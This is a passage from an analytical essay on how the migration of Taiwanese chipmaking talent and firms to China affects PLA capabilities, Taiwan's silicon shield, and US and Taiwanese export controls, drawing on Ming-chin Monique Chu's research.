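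Chu argues that resources from Taiwan improved the PLA's capability for such attacks. This is plausible as far as skills go, because altering a chip without breaking it requires an understanding of chip design and manufacturing. But an attacker also needs an opportunity, and the migration provides one only if foreign buyers put chips from China into important equipment. If an American weapons maker buys its chips from a fab in Hsinchu, it has to worry about tampering by people who work at that fab, however good SMIC becomes.

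Chu's claim is also only about capability. It would be true even if the PLA had never tampered with a chip, and it gives no reason to think that the PLA has. Chinese official media blurred the distinction between capability and action in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, by suggesting that US chip companies had helped the National Security Agency collect data abroad. The China Story's *Semiconductors, Supply Chains, and the Fate of Taiwan* points out that there was no public evidence for this. The companies surely had the technical ability, but anyone who doesn't accept that as proof against them should apply the same standard to China.

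The fear of hardware Trojans also gives the PLA a reason to replace foreign chips in its own communications networks. If Taiwanese know-how made that possible, the chip industry's migration to China protected the country against Trojans as well as helping it make them, and the protection is easier to document.

### Has the military balance shifted?

To show that the balance of power has shifted towards Beijing, Chu would need evidence that the PLA gained something it would not otherwise have had, and that this gain was large compared with other changes over the same years, such as those in budgets, ships and training.

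The migration has probably contributed little to China's long-range missiles. The DF-5, an intercontinental missile whose onboard computer came from the 771 Institute, entered service in the early 1980s, long before SMIC existed. According to Lee and Boyle, the institute may handle as much as 85% of research and development on China's aerospace mission computers. As of 2020, the most advanced process it had publicly reported was 350 nanometres, while TSMC was mass-producing chips at 5 nanometres. If the institute's own foundries make the guidance chips, the missiles need neither SMIC nor Taiwanese engineers. But Lee and Boyle suspect that the institute mostly integrates devices, so it may get some of its chips elsewhere. They found no clear record of its dealings.

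For its advanced chips, the PLA has relied on factories that never moved to China. Its AI chips depended on American technology and on production in Taiwan and South Korea, according to research cited in *U.S. Tightens Chip Export Rules to China, Hitting Nvidia and AMD*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. This security externality comes from ordinary trade, and it would have existed even if Taiwan's whole chip industry had stayed on the island.

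Satellite navigation, drones, radar and space electronics fall between old missiles and advanced AI. The migration plausibly helped the PLA in these areas, mainly by making it less dependent on foreign suppliers. The evidence falls far short of showing that this would change the outcome of a war.

SMIC's recent progress could make the migration more important. It has produced a 7-nanometre phone chip and a line of AI chips for Huawei, according to MERICS, a German think tank on China. If the PLA comes to rely on SMIC for AI chips, a company that Taiwanese engineers helped to start will be supplying some of the PLA's most advanced systems. But Taiwan deserves less of the credit as China's industry learns to do more for itself. Hua Hong, which probably lagged well behind SMIC in 2008, is now preparing its own 7-nanometre production. Chinese equipment makers, including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier,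 are helping it, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*.

Chu's claim that the flow of resources affected relations among the three governments needs much less proof, because governments act on what they fear and can do so without first finding a company's chips in a weapon. Lin recounts that US officials warned Taiwanese diplomats in 2019 about Huawei's use of TSMC chips. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export-control list and cited the prevention of arms proliferation, TechCentral reported.

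## What integration means for Taiwan and its relations with the United States

The migration could harm Taiwan even if none of its know-how reached a Chinese weapon. Chu also lists economic insecurity, a narrowing technology gap and the fear of losing critical chips among the harms. Taipei, Washington and Beijing have different interests in each.

### Jobs, exports and the industrial base

In March 2002, as Taipei prepared to lift its ban on fabs in China, a commentary in the Taipei Times (2002) argued that the two sides of the Strait were in zero-sum competition, with China gaining the output and jobs that Taiwan lost. A company might not care where it made its chips, but Taiwanese society would suffer because the chip industry drove the rest of the economy.

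This argument assumes a fixed amount of chip-making, but world demand grew enough for Taiwan's foundries to expand at home while SMIC grew in Shanghai. Chu's 2008 article concerns the industrial base, which usually means the plants, skills and suppliers a country can draw on in war and peace. Taiwan had built its chip industry partly with defence in mind. According to Daily Maverick (2025), the planners of the Hsinchu science park, which opened in 1980, hoped that its companies would produce at least a tenth of Taiwan's GDP and that the park would support the defence industry. Hsinchu did not empty out, but if it had, Taiwan's security would have suffered as well as its economy.

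Taiwan now relies heavily on chips, and *Has the Shield Become a Snare?*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, treats this lack of diversification as a vulnerability. Chris Miller, who wrote a well-known history of the industry, explained in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan needs to compete in whole value chain not only in chips* that he wants Taiwan to compete in more than manufacturing.

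Taiwan's economic exposure to China comes largely through sales. For the NPR report *U.S.-China tensions are high*, Feng (2022) interviewed Frank Huang, the founder of the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip. Huang said that China bought all "our manufactured goods" and that "we can't pick a fight" with it. If executives like Huang persuade Taipei to soften its policy toward China, Beijing gains influence without threatening anyone. That would count as a security effect even under a strict definition. Washington wants such ties to shrink, but it does not have to replace the customers that Taiwanese firms would lose.

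### Is Taiwan's lead narrowing?

SMIC was one process generation behind Taiwan in 2002 and again in 2008. Douglas Fuller of Copenhagen Business School told a roundtable in February 2024 that China could make 5-nanometre chips, according to Jesus College, Cambridge's *China and the global semiconductor industry*. TSMC was then selling 3-nanometre chips, so on Fuller's figure the gap was still one generation, as it had been in 2008.

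The gap between TSMC and Chinese fabs may have been wider. A month earlier, a teardown had shown that the 5-nanometre processor in a Huawei laptop was made by TSMC, not a Chinese fab. TSMC began producing 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025.

At the same roundtable, Chu was less impressed than Fuller. She said China had raised its share of world capacity but lagged behind its competitors in technology, efficiency and sustainability. An inefficient fab, which gets few working chips from each wafer, can still supply an army that will pay whatever the chips cost, but it will struggle to take TSMC's commercial customers. Taiwan's lead may therefore protect its economy better than its security.

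China has also missed its own targets. Its "Made in China 2025" plan aimed for 70% domestic production by 2025, and King's College London's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* describes semiconductors as the plan's underperformer.

China is catching up faster in older chips. OSW found that US restrictions on the most advanced chips had led China to invest more in older ones. The restrictions, which Washington adopted to protect its lead over China, thus increased competition for Taiwanese foundries that specialise in older processes, such as UMC. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Defiant Chip Strategy* (2024) warns that China's rise as a chip producer could hurt export-dependent Taiwan.

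Washington wants the United States and its partners to stay ahead of China, wherever the fabs are, while Taipei needs the newest fabs to be in Taiwan. A TSMC plant in Arizona helps with Washington's aim but works against Taipei's.

### Who could cut off whom?

Supply denial means cutting off chips that a state needs and cannot make itself. In 2008, Chu listed the foreign supply of critical chips among the challenges facing Taiwan and the United States and argued that a "Taiwan factor" made the risks worse.

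The United States would be directly exposed to Beijing if its weapons makers relied on fabs in China. But it depends much more on Taiwan, a friendly supplier with much of its production less than 100 miles from the Chinese coast (NPR, 2025). A war or blockade would stop shipments even if TSMC wanted to continue them. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) cites estimates that a major disruption could raise American prices for logic chips, the kind that do the computing, by more than 50% and significantly impair defence readiness. This exposure comes from the factories that stayed in Taiwan, so the migration to China did not cause it.

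China has more experience of losing its supply. In 2020 Washington barred foundries that used American technology from making chips for Huawei. Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, told the roundtable at Jesus College, Cambridge that Taiwanese companies had been happy to run one supply chain for China and another for everyone else. Then they lost Huawei's business, and Taiwan chose to support US policy. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *When Globalisation Meets Geopolitics in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) classes Taiwan with Japan and South Korea as "in-between countries" that tend not to take sides, but by Duchâtel's account Taiwan has sided with the United States.

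China still depended acutely on imported chips and foreign chipmaking technology in 2023, according to Tiffert's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*. Its plans for AI make this dependence more serious. The China Story notes that Beijing wants AI for an "intelligent" military as well as for industry, and that TSMC leads in the chips this requires.

The migration of Taiwanese engineers makes China safer in this respect. As they help SMIC raise its yields, China becomes a little harder to cut off and Washington's threats weaken. Chu told Feng that Taiwanese talent had become an important pillar of China's progress, and that America had to use its technology and its role as Taiwan's protector "to really exert pressures on Chinese firms".

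That is a policy recommendation, and her research on the migration does not establish whether it would work. Pressure also gives China a reason to replace foreign suppliers. At the Cambridge roundtable, Chu said Beijing had reinforced its import-substitution policies in 2022 in response to tighter export controls.

### The case for a silicon shield

Trade with China could also make Taiwan safer, as liberals would expect, since a war that stopped the supply of Taiwanese chips would hurt Chinese factories too. Chu used similar reasoning in her 2018 evidence to the House of Lords International Relations Committee, although she was discussing the South China Sea, not chips or Taiwan. She said that war between China and the United States would mean "mutually assured destruction in economic terms", and that China's leaders would have to think carefully because the Communist Party's legitimacy rests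 on growth.

The silicon shield is the claim that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips protects Taiwan from attack. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, made this case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. In King's College London's summary, a Chinese invasion would do so much economic damage that Taiwan's allies would have to defend it. Asian leaders from Singapore to Taipei had acted on the same hope earlier, joining American supply chains partly to strengthen the US commitment to protect them, according to The Diplomat's *Chip War* (2022).

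The shield works only if Taiwan's chips are hard to replace. Estimates of Taiwan's share vary widely. Los Angeles Times' *Training the world's next microchip leaders has only gotten harder* (2024) gives a fifth of all chips and 69% of the most advanced, while ISDP (2025) gives 60% and 95%. The 60% is probably a share of contract manufacturing, which leaves out chips that companies such as Intel make to their own designs. The share of "advanced" chips depends on which chips count as advanced. Even if the lower figures are right, losing Taiwan's supply would leave other countries badly short.

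According to The Diplomat's article, any large conflict would disable Taiwan's chip industry, if not destroy it. This gives Beijing a reason not to start a war, but it weakens America's reason to join one, because fighting for Taiwan would not quickly restore chip production once the fabs had stopped. A president who cared only about chips would have a strong motive to threaten intervention but a much weaker one to carry out the threat, and Beijing could recognize this.

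Finally, Beijing must care enough about chips for them to affect its decision. But Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told the *New York Times* that China would neither invade because of semiconductors nor hold back because of them, the *Taipei Times* reported in 2023. If Liu was right, chips do not make Taiwan much of a target either.

Other countries' dependence on Taiwan's chips can also hurt Taiwan. In 2021 a Taipei Times commentary warned that the chip industry could become a "terrible political liability" for Taiwan and urged its friends to be careful how they used the argument. A government that feels dangerously dependent on Taiwan may decide to build fabs at home instead of defending the island. Lin (2023) finds that the United States, the European Union and China all now view this interdependence as a source of instability and are investing in domestic production.

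Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, argues that belief in the shield has probably contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending, which would be a drawback even if the shield worked. Collins and Erickson (2023) consider in *Silicon Hegemon* whether China could take over the industry without invading. If coercion left the fabs running, Beijing would avoid the loss that is supposed to deter it.

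The migration weakens China's reasons for restraint. Dependence can restrain Beijing only while China cannot make the chips itself and can still buy them from Taiwan. Taiwanese engineers at SMIC help China make its own chips, and American export controls limit what it can buy from Taiwan. If China already cannot buy TSMC's best chips, it has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories. These effects can arise even if neither Taiwanese companies nor Washington intends them.

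Wu Jieh-min, a sociologist at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, has proposed a "Silicon Shield 2.0", in which Taiwan would integrate fully into the international production network and play a larger role in global economic security, according to the Taipei Times. Wu's version relies more on other countries' interest in Taiwan than on Chinese purchases, so export controls weaken it less, but it is more vulnerable to those countries building their own fabs.

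### What the two governments control

Taiwan has loosened some of its old limits on investment in China. In 2015 it allowed companies to build a total of up to three wholly owned fabs there for 300-millimetre wafers, if their technology was at least one generation behind Taiwan's. It has since become more cautious about moving technology to any country. In April 2025 legislators gave the government power to refuse overseas investments that would harm national security or economic development. Later that year officials described an "N-2" rule, which keeps TSMC's foreign plants two generations behind its newest process at home.

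Separate laws cover technology and staff. In 2022 Taiwan introduced prison terms of up to 12 years for the most serious leaks of "national core key technologies". The first official list of these technologies, published in December 2023, had 22 entries, including chip-making at 14 nanometres and below. People working on core technologies with substantial government funding need permission to travel to China, but this rule doesn't cover many engineers on privately funded projects.

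American controls reach further because so many fabs use American tools. The Entity List requires suppliers to obtain a licence but does not ban all sales, and RSIS (2024) notes that Washington continued to issue licences for Chinese firms. In October 2022 the United States added broad controls on advanced chips, the machines that make them and human assistance in making them. Officials were particularly concerned about chips for military AI. Huang told Feng that the sudden change was "a huge problem" for engineers in China with US citizenship. Washington could order some of Taiwan's engineers to stop work, which Taipei had struggled to do for two decades.

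These controls also change with American policy. At the end of 2025 Washington withdrew TSMC's standing permission to send American equipment to its Nanjing plant and replaced it with a yearly licence. That December President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue, and a rule followed in January 2026. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Washington was now permitting sales much like those it had tried for years to stop.

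### The TSMC chip in Huawei's AI processor

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made chip inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. Huawei had been unable to order such chips legally since 2020. TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company linked to Bitmain, after finding that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

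The law already banned the sale, but TSMC had not identified the real customer. Taiwan's limits on investment and hiring could not have prevented the sale, which did not require anyone to build a plant in China or move there. By contrast, TSMC had apparently made the laptop processor from the January teardown in 2020, before the ban took full effect, so the controls came too late to stop Huawei from building up a stockpile.

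The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the chips involved in the Sophgo leak. The US government ordered TSMC to stop sending advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it also introduced a rule that treats advanced processors from a foundry as restricted AI chips unless a trusted designer or packaging company shows otherwise, so the foundry can no longer use ignorance as an excuse. Reuters reported that April that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. Such a penalty would give companies a financial reason to consider the security risks of an order, which is the standard remedy for an externality. But enforcement still depends on somebody finding the chip, and in this case that happened only after Huawei had received its supply.

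### Pressure from Washington

Robert Tsao, the former UMC chairman whom prosecutors pursued over He Jian, now supports cutting technological ties with China. "If Uncle Sam says to decouple, we have to follow," he told Feng. Following the United States is harder for Taiwan when Washington also wants Taiwan's factories.

In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in the United States to $165 billion. That September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs, and Taipei refused. In January 2026 the two governments announced a deal in which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, has described the company's expansion abroad as a response to customers. "We don't know politics. That's between the governments," he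 told NPR.

The move makes America's chip supply less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan, but it may also reduce America's interest in preventing one, which could make Taiwan less secure. Colley Hwang, the president of the technology news company Digitimes, thinks such fears are misplaced and expects Taiwan to keep its edge, according to the Taipei Times. That is plausible as long as TSMC introduces each new process in Taiwan first. But at the Cambridge roundtable in February 2024, Fuller said TSMC had no intention of building advanced capacity outside Taiwan. About a year later, its Arizona plant was making 4-nanometre chips, and American pressure could change the two-generation rule as well.

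Taiwan and the United States also compete for people. In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice-president who had joined Intel, because it feared he would pass on trade secrets. Taiwanese prosecutors searched Lo's homes, and Intel denied wrongdoing. The US government had become one of Intel's largest shareholders three months earlier, so Taipei was investigating a possible leak to a company partly owned by its main protector.

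Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney said in an interview for Wu and Gorin's *TSMC-Intel Probe and Taiwan's Silicon Shield* that debates about technology security increasingly concern people as well as hardware. In what appears to be a recording of the same interview on Dailymotion, she added that the case will probably cause friction because TSMC and Intel are both partners and competitors.

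Leaks to allies had already become a concern for Taiwan. Prospect Journal's *Taiwan's Silicon Shield is Under Threat* describes how TSMC detected "unauthorized activities" at its plants in August 2025. Prosecutors then charged three engineers with taking TSMC's 2-nanometre trade secrets to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment. Taiwan can lose its lead through a leak to Japan or America, even though such a leak does not arm the PLA. Taipei therefore has reason to restrict some transfers that Washington would welcome.

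### Chu's work on whether the controls succeed

Taiwan would lose some benefits of integration even if these controls were enforced perfectly, because it cannot keep China dependent on its chips while helping the United States withhold them.

Chu has continued to discuss these questions in public, including at a March 2022 round table on the Russia-Ukraine crisis and chips, which Judy Lin transcribed in *Political economists' views over Russia-Ukraine crisis, China and semiconductors (Part 2)*. After an earlier talk by Chu in Cambridge, the audience discussed Washington's request that East Asian chip companies hand over data, according to Jesus College's *China's pursuit of semiconductor independence*.

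Her new project compares economic statecraft, the use of economic tools for strategic ends, in the United States, China and Taiwan. The Chiang Ching-Kuo Foundation, which funds research on Taiwan and China, is supporting it with €78,000 from July 2025 to June 2028. The University of Southampton's *Dr Ming-chin Monique Chu* lists the project's questions: what drives the three governments' strategic aims in semiconductors, how their policies work at home and abroad, and what makes those policies more or less effective. To answer the last question, Chu will have to work out which of China's failures the controls caused and which would have happened anyway.
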